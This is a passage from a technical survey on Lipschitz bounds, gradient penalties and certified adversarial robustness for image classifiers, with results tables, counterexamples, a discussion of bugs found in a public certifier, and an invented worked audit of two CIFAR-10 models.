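| Interpolations between the two training points | 200 | 4 |
| Steepest point within 0.1 of each training point | 5,000 | 4 |

Interpolation works especially well here. The average squared slope along a segment is at least the square of the average slope, which is 4 for any function that fits both points, and only the straight line reaches that minimum.

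These remedies are much weaker in 3,072 dimensions. Suppose the cliff lies 0.04 from a training image in one direction. A random perturbation of length 0.1 spreads over all the dimensions, so it typically moves the image by only 0.1/√3072, or 0.0018, along that direction. Reaching the cliff would take a movement 22 times as large, which in practice never happens. The perturbation would need a length of about 2.2, sixteen times the usual test radius, before its typical movement along that direction reached the cliff.

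Interpolating between a pair of images samples only one direction from each image, and few of the sampled points are close to either one. If two CIFAR-10 images are 4.58 apart, only 6% of the segment between them lies within 36/255 of either end.

An attack usually searches for the right direction by following the gradient. If it starts in an exactly flat region, it has no gradient to follow, and a random start of length 0.1 will not leave the region. Real networks are rarely exactly flat, so an attack usually has a gradient to follow. Even then, the gradient norm at the point it finds is only a lower bound on the largest gradient norm in the ball.

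*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a similar counterexample. The CLEVER score uses gradients sampled at random points near an input to estimate the local Lipschitz constant. Goodfellow put a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network. The staircase rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels and joins neighbouring levels by narrow, steep ramps. The combined function hardly differs from the original network, so the original's adversarial examples still work, apart from the rounding. But as the ramps narrow, the probability that any sampled point has a non-zero gradient approaches zero.

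*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) responds that sampling many randomly perturbed images is likely to escape a region where the gradient is uninformative. This argument is reasonable if the flat region is small in every direction, but not if it extends 0.04 in the direction that matters, as the calculation above shows. Goodfellow's staircase is also an extreme construction. On a 3,072-value image, each ramp must occupy far less than 1/3,072 of its step, or some pixel will usually be on a ramp and the gradient will not be zero. Both counterexamples prove that a fragile classifier can have small gradients at sampled points, but they are not evidence that ordinary training produces such a classifier.

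### Curvature

A limit on how fast the gradient can change would turn a measurement at one point into a bound on the whole ball. Suppose that the gradient of f changes by at most H times the distance moved. At distance t from x, the slope is then at most ‖∇f(x)‖ + H·t. Adding up these slopes from 0 to ε gives the largest possible change in the output:

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ ε·‖∇f(x)‖ + ½·H·ε²

for any perturbation δ of length at most ε. With a gradient norm of 1, an H of 10 and a radius of 36/255, the bound is 0.141 + 0.100, or 0.241. The first term is what the penalty controls, and the second is what it leaves open.

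Under the bound H, a function that starts from a zero gradient can rise by at most ½·H·0.05² within a distance of 0.05. Climbing from −1 to 0 therefore requires H to be at least 800. Any smaller H would rule out the cliff, because a zero gradient at the training point would then guarantee that the boundary is more than 0.05 away.

ReLU networks have no finite H unless they are linear, because their gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. In the example, the slope goes from 0 to 100 at a single point. Smooth activations do give a finite H. Softplus, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, is a rounded version of ReLU whose slope changes at a rate of at most β/4. For a network with one hidden layer of such units, input weights W and output weights aᵢ, H is at most

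(β/4)·max|aᵢ|·‖W‖²

This expression contains the spectral norm of a weight matrix, so proving that the curvature is small requires the same control of the weights that the local penalty was meant to avoid. As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound grows without limit. Penalising the curvature only at the training points has the same problem as penalising the gradient there, because a function can rise steeply but smoothly between two training points and have zero gradient and zero curvature at both.

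### Covering the space

Another approach is to measure the gradient at enough points that every input is close to one of them. This also needs a finite H, to limit how much the gradient can change between an input and the nearest measured point, and it takes far too many points in high dimensions. In the ℓ∞ norm, a ball of radius 0.05 is a box with sides of 0.1, so covering the unit cube takes ten boxes along each axis. That is 100 boxes in 2 dimensions and 10³⁰⁷² in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

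Covering only the perturbation ball around one image still takes far too many points. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of half the radius has 1/2³⁰⁷² of the volume, so covering an ℓ2 ball with balls of half its radius takes at least 2³⁰⁷² of them, which is more than 10⁹²⁴. Natural images alone would need far fewer points if they vary in only a few independent ways (10²⁰ for 20 ways, at ten points each), but an attacker can move an image in all 3,072 dimensions.

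### Averages and single points

Even at the training points, the usual penalty limits only an average. If the mean squared gradient norm over 50,000 training images is 1, a single image can have a gradient norm of about 224 if the gradient is zero at all the others. One such image would hardly affect robust accuracy. The average also limits how common large gradients can be, so at most 1% of the images in this example can have a gradient norm of 10 or more. This makes the average a reasonable target for limiting typical sensitivity, but it doesn't guarantee a small gradient at any particular image.

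Cerviño and colleagues replace the average with a limit at every data point. They minimise the largest squared gradient norm, subject to a cap on the average loss. Their algorithm weights the points, with an average weight of 1, and shifts weight towards those with the largest gradients. If two points have squared gradient norms of 9 and 1, equal weights give a penalty of 5, while weights of 2 and 0 give 9, the larger of the two. They estimate the gradients from differences in output between neighbouring data points. They prove that, under certain conditions on the loss, the network and the sample, the solution comes close to satisfying the limit over the whole data manifold.

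This removes the weakness of averaging but still allows the cliff. The gradient is zero at both training points in the example, so changing the weights doesn't change the penalty. Differences in output between the points don't distinguish the cliff from the straight line either, since both rise by 2 over a distance of 1.

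## Measured sensitivity away from the training points

The cliff function in the previous section proves that penalizing sensitivity at the training points need not reduce it elsewhere, but ordinary training may never produce such a function. Experiments have measured how far the reduction spreads in trained networks, and the results differ between regions far from all data, regions near new test images, and the rest of the perturbation ball around each training image.

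### Far from the data

Rosca and colleagues mapped the local sensitivity of networks trained on 50 points from the "two moons" dataset. They divided the plane into 2,500 equal cells, drew 2,500 random pairs of points in each, and recorded the largest ratio of output change to the distance between the points. The gradient penalty constrained the function mostly around the training data, while spectral normalization made it smoother everywhere. The colour scales differ between methods, so the maps are more useful for seeing where each method acts than for comparing how strongly.

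A classifier must be somewhat steep away from the data, because its output has to change in the gap between the two crescents. If the gap is 0.3 wide at its narrowest, a network with a Lipschitz limit of 1 can change its score by at most 0.3 there, which leaves very small margins on both sides. With a limit of 10, the score can change by up to 3. This explains why raising the limit or enlarging the scale of the data restored most of the fit lost to spectral normalization.

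A flat region around the data is also weak evidence that a penalty caused it. Roman Novak and colleagues reported in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) that trained networks have smaller Jacobian norms near the training data than away from it. They measured the Jacobian of the class probabilities, which barely change where a network is very confident, so the softmax may account for part of the difference. In Khromov and Singh's two-input network, trained without a penalty, the largest Jacobian norms were almost the same near the training data as away from it.

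The maps estimate sensitivity by sampling random directions, which works well only in low dimensions. In the plane, 2,500 random directions are almost certain to include one very close to the steepest. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the best of 2,500 random directions would typically show about 6% of the slope of a function with one output. The contrast between global constraints and local penalties far from the data is therefore clear for small networks with two inputs, and it fits how each method works, but the same experiment could not establish it for image classifiers.

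### Around test images

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched for steep directions instead of sampling them. For each test image x, they ran ten gradient steps to find a point x′ in the ℓ∞ ball around x that makes

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞

as large as possible, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes in the outputs. They then averaged the results over the images. The values are not comparable with ℓ2 constants, and each is a lower estimate because the search can miss the steepest point.

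They compared ordinary training with several methods meant to improve robustness. Gradient regularization is a local penalty on the input gradient. Locally linear regularization penalises the difference between the loss and a straight-line approximation of it inside the ball. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, penalises the difference between the predictions for an image and an attacked copy. The table gives the average measured constant, then accuracy in percent without and with a ten-step attack. The ball's radius was 0.031 (about 8/255) for CIFAR-10 and 0.005 for Restricted ImageNet, which contains a subset of ImageNet's classes.

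| Training method | CIFAR-10 constant | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet constant | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.7 | 93.8 / 0.0 | 32,229 | 93.5 / 7.9 |
| Gradient regularization | 28.5 | 80.7 / 21.3 | 887 | 88.5 / 62.1 |
| Locally linear regularization | 94.7 | 91.4 / 22.1 | 4,796 | 93.4 / 52.6 |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 83.5 / 43.5 | 288 | 90.3 / 82.3 |
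| TRADES, strongest setting | 13.1 | 84.5 / 48.6 | 201 | 88.9 / 82.1 |

Gradient regularization lowered the measured constant around test images by a factor of 15 on CIFAR-10 and 36 on Restricted ImageNet. These images were not used in training, so the effect of a local penalty can extend to new images and some distance around them. The size of the effect varies. On MNIST, the constant fell from 67 to 26 in a smaller network, but only from 23 to 20 in a larger one.

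A low average constant did not guarantee robustness. On CIFAR-10, gradient regularization and adversarial training produced almost the same constant, but the adversarially trained network was twice as accurate under attack. TRADES at its weakest setting came even closer to gradient regularization's constant, at 28.0, and had 43.7% accuracy under attack.

Different margins could explain this. A constant of 28.5 allows the scores to change by a total of about 0.88 at the edge of the ball, which cannot overturn a margin of 2 but may overturn one of 0.5. A penalty can also lower the constant simply by shrinking all the scores and their margins. The average may also hide a minority of very steep images, and the ten-step search may underestimate some networks more than others. The published averages are not enough to separate these explanations.

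Yang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training and related methods produce considerably smoother classifiers than gradient regularization does. Their Restricted ImageNet and MNIST results mostly support this. On CIFAR-10, however, gradient regularization and standard adversarial training differ mainly in accuracy under attack and barely in the measured Lipschitz constant.

### Inside the training balls

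The same experiments show where gradient regularization fell short. Yang and colleagues report both the test accuracy under attack and how far it fell from the training accuracy under attack, so adding the two gives the training accuracy.

| CIFAR-10 network | Training images, no attack (%) | Training images, attacked (%) | Test images, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient regularization | 94.9 | 25.3 | 21.3 |
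| Adversarial training | 99.8 | 93.5 | 43.5 |
| TRADES, strongest setting | 98.9 | 91.2 | 48.6 |

The network with gradient regularization classified almost 95% of the training images correctly, but the attack changed most of those predictions within a distance of 0.031. The network therefore failed mainly inside the balls around the training images, where the penalty was meant to protect it. The little robustness the penalty gave carried over almost completely to the test images. Adversarial training made predictions robust around most training images, but half of that robustness was lost on new images. Dropout reduced this loss for TRADES, raising accuracy under attack on the test images from 48.6% to 52.3% and lowering the measured constant from 13.1 to 8.1.

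The closest two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞, nearly seven times the attack radius, so overlapping balls cannot explain the failure. The separation theorem of Yang and colleagues implies that some classifier is correct throughout every training ball. A stronger penalty might have protected more of each ball, but the one tested already reduced clean test accuracy more than adversarial training did.

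In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proved a result that helps to explain the difference. They studied a form of adversarial training in which the attacker looks for the perturbation that moves the raw scores furthest, and the loss penalises the distance moved. They showed that this is equivalent to penalising the operator norm of a matrix that depends on the data. The operator norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If ℓ2 distances are used for both inputs and scores, it is the spectral norm.

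At a very small radius, this kind of adversarial training in effect penalizes the Jacobian's spectral norm, much as ordinary adversarial training penalizes the loss gradient. If no ReLU switches on or off inside the ball, a perturbation δ changes the scores by exactly J(x)·δ. Each step of the attack then multiplies δ by JᵀJ and scales it back to the ball, which is power iteration on the Jacobian.

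In a larger ball, units switch and the attack can find steep regions that a penalty at the centre misses. The gap between 25% and 93% on the CIFAR-10 training images is consistent with such regions being common within a radius of 0.031. This gap doesn't test the theorem directly, because the attack in standard adversarial training raises the classification loss instead of the distance between score vectors.

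### Noisy neighbours

Penalising the function at random points near each training image is a cheap way to cover more of the ball. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, tried this on an embedding network φ, which turns an image into a short vector for a simple classifier to use. For each training image x they draw one neighbour y by adding Gaussian noise, and penalise

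max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²·‖x − y‖²)

The penalty is zero if the network stretches the distance between x and y by a factor of at most L. The paper sets L to 0.032 and also reports how often the trained network exceeded this limit on the same kind of pairs. Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Penalty weight | Pairs over the limit (%) | Average stretch | Clean accuracy (%) |
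|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 25 | 0.028 | 98.3 |
| MNIST | 100 | 4 | 0.021 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95 | 0.081 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 40 | 0.034 | 67.0 |
| Imagenette | 10 | 55 | 0.041 | 66.5 |
| Imagenette | 100 | 13 | 0.023 | 30.7 |

With the default weight of 10, almost every sampled pair on CIFAR-10 exceeded the limit, even though the penalty acts on pairs of this kind. A weight of 100 enforced the limit better but cut Imagenette accuracy by more than half from the 76.4% reached at a weight of 1. Khan and colleagues therefore describe their networks' robustness as empirical and not certified.

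Even if every sampled pair met the limit, the network could exceed it in its steepest direction. The MNIST network turns 784 inputs into 16 outputs. If it were linear over the distance to a neighbour, it could respond to at most 16 perpendicular directions, while random noise spreads evenly over all 784. On average, only 16/784 of the noise's squared length would lie in directions the network responds to, so its largest stretch would be at least √(784/16), or 7, times its average stretch. An average of 0.028 would therefore imply a largest stretch of at least 0.196, six times the limit. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs and 64 outputs, the same calculation gives at least 0.56. Real networks are not linear over such distances, but the calculation shows that the average stretch over random directions can be far below the largest.

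On MNIST, the penalty raised the average ℓ2 distance needed to change the prediction of a network with an ordinary linear classifier from 0.91 to 1.79. This is still well below 2.8, the typical distance to the random neighbours at which training had checked the function. The most robust combination paired the penalty with a classifier that assigns each image to the class of the nearest stored example. It kept 53% accuracy on MNIST under ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.2, while the accuracy of every network trained without the penalty fell to near zero. On CIFAR-10, the distance needed to fool this classifier was 0.194 both with and without the penalty. These results come from a single preprint with small networks, and each attack used only one random start, so the MNIST gain needs confirmation under stronger attacks.

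Sampling gradients instead of pairs of points removes the need to sample directions, because the gradient at a point gives the slope in every direction. But the sampled points can still miss the place where the gradient is largest. Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues introduced the CLEVER score in 2018 to address this by extrapolation. They take the largest gradient norm from each batch of random points and fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. The distribution's upper limit is their estimate of the local Lipschitz constant, and the robustness score is the margin divided by that estimate.

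The estimate can exceed every norm in the sample, but only if the sample contains some sign of the steep region. Goodfellow's staircase is flat at nearly all randomly sampled points, so the method has nothing to extrapolate from. In reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* defends larger samples and also proposes treating the staircase as if it had a slope of 1 when computing gradients, so that the evaluator measures the fragile network behind it. This works for a separate component that the evaluator knows about, but if the trained weights themselves make the function flat at the sampled points, there is no component to bypass.

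The evidence favours searching the training balls for adversarial points over sampling them. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, a penalty at the centre left most of the balls vulnerable to attack, while training on attacked points protected most of them against a similar attack. These results do not settle how well a local penalty protects the smaller ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 that is usually used to test certified training. The corners of the ℓ∞ ball are about 1.7 from its centre in ℓ2 distance, roughly twelve times that radius.

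### Rare steep images

An average can hide a few very sensitive images, so Martnishn and Anderson (2026), in *Layer-Wise Derivative Controlled Networks*, recorded the 99th percentile and maximum of the input-gradient norm as well as its mean. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST with three random starts for each setting. The table gives the results for the largest ReLU networks, with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units.

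| Method | Accuracy (%) | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 97.97 | 0.102 | 3.63 | 8.35 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 97.88 | 0.108 | 3.76 | 9.06 |
| Layer-wise penalty | 97.24 | 0.082 | 1.68 | 2.97 |
| Spectral normalization | 95.90 | 0.082 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Without a penalty, one image in a hundred had a gradient norm at least 35 times the average. The mean is almost no help in predicting such large values. The layer-wise penalty and spectral normalization produced the same mean gradient norm, but the largest norm under the layer-wise penalty was three times the largest under spectral normalization.

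Martnishn and Anderson use these results to argue that an ordinary input-gradient penalty leaves extreme gradients nearly four times as high as their layer-wise penalty does, but their table mostly supports a factor of two to three. More seriously, the networks trained with the input-gradient penalty were almost identical to those trained without any penalty, in accuracy and in every measure of sensitivity. The input-gradient penalty was evidently too weak to have an effect, so the experiment cannot show how high extreme gradients would have been under a stronger one.

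The layer-wise penalty is a local penalty. It sums the squared Frobenius norms of the Jacobians from the input to each layer, measured at the images in each training batch. It cut the 99th percentile of sensitivity by more than half and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, while spectral normalization cut it by 82% and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. Both methods trade accuracy for lower sensitivity, and the table doesn't show which would reduce sensitivity more at equal accuracy.

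Spectral normalization worked this well only with ReLU. The preprint's own architecture transforms each unit's value with a learned cubic polynomial, whose slope is unbounded. In the smallest networks of this kind, normalizing the weights lowered the largest gradient only from 26.9 to 18.1, because a layerwise bound requires a limit on the slope of every activation as well as on the norm of every matrix. For the same reason, a network with cubic activations generally has no finite global Lipschitz constant, although the preprint claims that its penalty provides one.

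On CIFAR-10, the cubic architecture with the layer-wise penalty was about one percentage point more accurate than an ordinary classifier head under a ten-step attack. It was also 2.3 points more accurate on average on images with natural corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, which are another kind of input away from the training data. But the two heads differed in their activations and other details, so the penalty may not have caused these gains.

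### Wider networks

How tightly a local penalty controls sensitivity also depends on the network's width. Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and estimated the local Lipschitz constant of the loss from the largest gradient along a ten-step attack. Wider networks generally had larger constants.

They also measured perturbation stability, the share of images whose predicted class stays the same under attack, whether or not it is correct. At the standard penalty weight of 6, making the network ten times as wide raised clean accuracy from 76.3% to 84.9% but lowered stability from 69.3% to 67.3%. Accuracy under attack still rose from 47.8% to 54.2%, but only because the wider network classified more clean images correctly. Raising the weight to 18 increased the wide network's stability to 72.0% and its accuracy under attack to 56.4%, the best result at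 that width. The best weight for the narrow network was 9.

Wu and colleagues support these measurements with a theorem that bounds the gradient of the loss by a multiple of the square root of the width. An upper bound that grows with width does not prove that the gradient grows, and the theorem assumes that the weights stay close to their random starting values. Larger size also does not always increase sensitivity. In the MNIST experiments of Yang and colleagues, the larger of the two networks had the lower measured constant under every training method, though width may not have been the only difference.

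There is good evidence from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 that a penalty weight tuned on a small network can be too weak for a wide one. The same may hold for gradient penalties, where reusing an old weight could result in a penalty that has almost no effect, as in the MNIST comparison above.

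## Choosing a method and checking what it achieved

Five questions are enough to choose between a global constraint and a local penalty in most cases. Their order matters because an early answer can rule out a method that does well on all the later questions.

| Question | Favours a global constraint | Favours a local penalty | Favours neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the user need a proof? | Yes | No, and adversarial training takes too long | No, and there is time for adversarial training |
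| 2. In which norm and at what radius? | ℓ2, around 36/255 | Either norm, without a proof | ℓ∞ with a proof, a larger ℓ2 radius, or changes such as rotation |
| 3. Can the architecture change? | Yes | No, but the weights can | Neither can change |
| 4. How much clean accuracy can go? | A few points on easy data, many on hard data | A few points, for a modest gain | None |
| 5. Will inputs stay near the training data? | No, or nobody knows | Yes | No, and predictions there must be correct |

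A local penalty cannot provide a proof of robustness, however small the gradients it produces. When no proof is needed, adversarial training is usually the better choice. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, compared training methods on one small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255. The adversarially trained network kept 70.8% accuracy under attack, but they could certify none of its predictions. Their own certified network kept 64.8% accuracy under attack and had a certified accuracy of 54.3%. A local penalty is a reasonable substitute for adversarial training when running a multi-step attack at every update would take too long.

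The choice of norm matters because an ℓ2 certificate gives only a weak ℓ∞ guarantee. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.0025, about two thirds of one 8-bit step. Certifying larger ℓ∞ changes requires a network designed for that norm or a verifier that works in it. At ℓ2 radii of 0.25 and above, randomized smoothing has certified more CIFAR-10 images than Lipschitz networks have, but its certificates have a small chance of being false. A slight rotation can change an image by much more than the certified radius in either norm, so neither an ℓ2 nor an ℓ∞ certificate covers it.

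A global constraint usually requires building the network from special layers. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certification, describes such methods as up to ten times faster than smoothing but compatible with fewer architectures. If the model has to remain an ordinary transformer, training can penalize its attention but can't provide a global certificate. If the model can't be retrained, smoothing can still be applied, though it works better on a model trained with noisy inputs.

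Like a global constraint, a local penalty can substantially reduce clean accuracy. The one that Yang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 lowered it by 13 points. A weaker penalty reduces accuracy less but also gives less protection.

A global Lipschitz bound certifies robustness at any input, including one unlike the training data, with one forward pass. The evidence for a local penalty comes from test images and applies only to similar ones. Neither approach ensures that the prediction on an input unlike the training data is correct.

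### Certified local bounds in training

There is a middle course, which is to prove an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant in the ball around each training image and train the network to keep it small. Huang and colleagues obtain such a bound by tightening the layerwise one:

1. For each hidden unit, compute an interval that contains its input for every image in the ball.
2. Find the units whose output cannot change inside the ball. If a ReLU's interval lies entirely below zero, its output is zero throughout.
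3. Delete each such unit's row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it, then multiply the spectral norms of the reduced matrices.

Deleting rows or columns never raises a matrix's spectral norm, so the resulting bound is never larger than the layerwise bound. The row and column for a unit that stays on throughout the ball must be kept, because the unit passes on every change in its input. Huang and colleagues make more units constant by clipping each ReLU at a learned upper limit, so that a unit whose input interval lies entirely above the limit is also constant.

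In their example, the first two weight matrices are both diag(3, 2, 1), the last is (1, 1, 1) and the ceiling is 1. The layerwise bound is 3 × 3 × √3, or 15.6. At the input (1, −1, 0) with a radius of 0.1, the first unit ranges from 2.7 to 3.3 before activation, which is above the ceiling, and the second ranges from −2.2 to −1.8, which is below zero. Only the third unit can vary in either hidden layer, so the bound falls to 1. With an ordinary ReLU, the first unit would also vary and the bound would be 3 × 3 × √2, or 12.7, so most of the improvement comes from the ceiling.

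Applying this bound to an already trained network barely raises its certified accuracy. Huang and colleagues applied it to a network trained with BCP, an earlier certified method that relies on the layerwise bound, and certified accuracy rose from 51.3% to 51.8%. Training with the new bound from the start gave 54.3% (the best of three runs, which averaged 54.0%) and raised clean accuracy from 65.7% to 70.7%. The layerwise bound fell from 11.35 in the BCP network to 7.89 in the new one, whose average local bound was 6.68, so most of the reduction was in the layerwise bound.

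Training with Huang and colleagues' local bound took 70 seconds per epoch, compared with 26 for BCP and 6.5 for GloRo, which uses only a global bound. Leino and colleagues point out that local bounds also need more memory, since each image in a batch has its own, and must be recomputed for each new input. Huang and colleagues avoided most of this work at test time. The layerwise bound certified 51.0% of the images, and the network misclassified another 35.2%, with or without an attack, so only the remaining 13.8% needed the local bound. Larger networks with purely global constraints have since certified over 80% of CIFAR-10 at the same radius, so the extra computation is hard to justify on accuracy alone.

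Bound propagation gives tighter local bounds for networks that are already trained. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) bounds the Jacobian over a whole ℓ∞ ball. A ReLU network's Jacobian is a product of weight matrices and diagonal matrices of slopes. A unit that cannot switch inside the ball has a slope of exactly 0 or 1, so units that are always on and units that are always off both help tighten the bound. If a unit might switch, its slope could be either value, and the paper's method encloses the possible results between two straight lines, which it carries through the remaining layers. Given more time, the method treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, bounds each and keeps the larger value.

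For a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues computed an average Lipschitz bound of 1.05 million, compared with 365 million from the product of layer norms, at 30 seconds per image. With the smaller bound, a margin of 10 would still give an ℓ∞ radius of only five millionths. They did not use their bound in training, and a 350-fold improvement is not enough to certify a network trained without any such bound.

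*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) reports certified local bounds that approach the gradient norm at the centre of the region as the region shrinks. In one test that norm was 0.0015, while the product of layer norms was 3 × 10¹⁰. No valid bound can fall below the gradient norm at the centre, so the bounds for very small regions could hardly be tighter. For large regions the paper recommends a global estimate, which takes less computation and is nearly as tight at that size.

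Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, change the network instead of the estimate. They find the ReLUs that loosen the bound most, replace them with learned straight lines, and fine-tune the network by adversarial training. A straight line has a known slope, so the bound can be computed without allowing for the ReLU switching on or off. They report local Lipschitz constants comparable to those of networks from certified training. However, their claim that such a replacement never raises the true local constant is false in general, so the finished network still needs its own certificate. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, which has slope 1, but replacing the first ReLU with x gives a slope of 2 for negative inputs.

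### A model certified on 98.42% of images and open to attack

Even when the theorem behind a certificate is correct, the program that issues it can contain mistakes. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the public code for GloRo and found three ways to make it issue false certificates.

The most serious problem was in the power iteration. The method divides a vector by its length at each step, and the code added 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. If a layer's weights are small enough, the vector's length is far below 10⁻⁹. Each division then leaves the vector too short, and the estimated norm shrinks towards zero.

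To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy, without robust training. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which changes neither the function nor its true layerwise bound. The GloRo code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test images the code had certified. Even without these examples, the 98.42% was suspicious, because Leino and colleagues had reached only 63% at the same radius with a network trained for certified robustness.

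The second flaw was that when several classes tied for the top score, the code left all of them out of the comparison instead of only the predicted class. It therefore certified any input that gave every class the same score, at any radius, even though such an input lies on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such an input by gradient descent. The third flaw was that with weights around 10⁻³⁸, the computed Lipschitz constant rounded to zero, so the code certified every input.

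All three flaws require someone to choose the weights or inputs carefully. Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool for proving that code meets its specification. The certifier computes in exact fractions, bounds norms from above by Gram iteration and rounds square roots up. On honestly trained networks, it agreed closely with the GloRo code. For an MNIST network at radius 0.3, it certified 95.74% of predictions as stable, and the GloRo code certified 95.76%. Attacks failed to change 97.46% of predictions, so the true share of stable predictions lies between 95.74% and 97.46%.

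The verified certifier took 17 minutes to bound this network and 19 hours to bound a CIFAR-10 network with 1,536 hidden units. Each prediction then took about 8 milliseconds. The certifier handles only dense ReLU networks without bias terms. Its proof assumes that the network computes in exact arithmetic, so it does not cover rounding errors in the deployed model.

### Checking a global claim

An evaluator should begin by listing every operation between the raw pixel values and the scores, because one omission invalidates the product. Some are easy to miss:

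- **Input scaling.** Dividing pixel values by 0.25 multiplies the Lipschitz constant by 4, so a radius of 0.4 in scaled values is only 0.1 in pixel values. If the colour channels have different divisors, the smallest one sets the factor.
- **Resizing.** Doubling an image's width and height by repeating pixels copies every change four times, which doubles its ℓ2 length.
- **Padding.** A norm computed for wrap-around edges at the original image size does not automatically hold for a layer that pads with zeros.
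- **The last layer.** Some methods, including Parseval training, leave its norm free.
- **A separate feature extractor.** Khan and colleagues prove that a radius of ε in feature space becomes ε/L at the input if the extractor has Lipschitz constant L. With no bound on L, there is no certificate for the image.

The estimate of each layer's norm should be an upper bound. If power iteration underestimates the norm by 1% in each of 20 layers, the product is 18% too low and every certified radius is 22% too large. The error can be much larger during training. When Huang and colleagues ran only two iterations from a random start at each update, their network reached 76.7% clean accuracy but only 0.5% certified accuracy in the final evaluation. With ten iterations, certified accuracy was 51.6%. A final evaluation that also stopped after two iterations could have hidden the failure. For final certificates,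 the evaluator should recompute all norms at high precision with Gram iteration or an exact method, and round every bound upwards.

Three quick tests catch many remaining mistakes. First, in a ReLU network without bias terms, halving one layer's weights and doubling the next layer's should leave the computed bound unchanged. Second, the Jacobian norm should not exceed the bound at any input. Third, no attack should succeed inside a certified radius, and a single success that rounding can't explain disproves the certificate.

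### Checking a local claim

Checking a claim that training has made a model less sensitive near the data requires searching for nearby points where it is still highly sensitive. The search should cover balls around test images, because the penalty was already applied to the training images.

Luo and colleagues look for the largest gradient by gradient ascent on the gradient norm. This works for smooth networks, but a ReLU network's Jacobian is constant within each linear region, so the gradient of its norm is zero there. The evaluator can instead search for two points in the ball with the largest ratio of output change to distance, as Yang and colleagues did with one point fixed at the test image. The Jacobian norm is at least as large as that ratio somewhere on the line segment between the two points.

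The evaluator should report the maximum and upper percentiles of the measured sensitivity as well as the mean, because a large maximum can refute a claim of low sensitivity, even though a small one cannot prove it.

Attacks test the predictions directly. An iterated gradient attack should run from several random starts, with enough steps that adding more no longer lowers accuracy. It should be paired with a gradient-free attack, such as a random search that keeps any change that lowers the margin, in case the function is flat at the test image. If the gradient-free attack succeeds more often, the gradients are probably misleading. Adversarial examples made for another network provide a further check. At a radius large enough to turn every image the same grey, a working attack should reduce accuracy to chance or below.

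Weak attacks have produced many inflated claims of robustness. Khan and colleagues recount that in 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein tested 49 published defences with AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one defence, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight.

### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two models classify CIFAR-10 images, and the target is an ℓ2 robustness radius of 36/255, or about 0.141. Model A has ten orthogonal layers, and its developer describes it as 1-Lipschitz. Model B is an ordinary network trained with a gradient penalty.

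The evaluator first rebuilds model A's bound. Dividing the pixels by 0.25 contributes a factor of 4. Each orthogonal layer has a verified norm of at most 1.002, which makes 1.02 for all ten. The last layer has a norm of at most 0.5. The proved bound is

4 × 1.02 × 0.5 = 2.04

A search in the balls around the test images finds a Jacobian norm of 1.7, so model A's true Lipschitz constant lies between 1.7 and 2.04. The evaluator then examines one correctly classified image for each model and runs attacks on all 10,000 test images.

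| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Proved bound on the constant | 2.04 | 50,000 |
| Largest Jacobian norm found | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Margin on the chosen image | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| Radius from the proved bound | 0.156 | 0.000014 |
| Radius from the largest norm found (not a certificate) | 0.187 | 0.177 |
| Distance to the nearest adversarial example found | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 90% |
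| Certified accuracy at 36/255 | 62% | 0% |
| Accuracy under attack at 36/255 | 68% | 70% |

For model A's image, the evaluator can claim that no change smaller than 0.156 alters the prediction, which covers the target radius. The 0.187 figure only shows how much a perfect estimate of the global constant could increase the certified radius. The developer's claimed constant of 1 would give a radius of 0.318, but the adversarial example at 0.25 rules out that radius.

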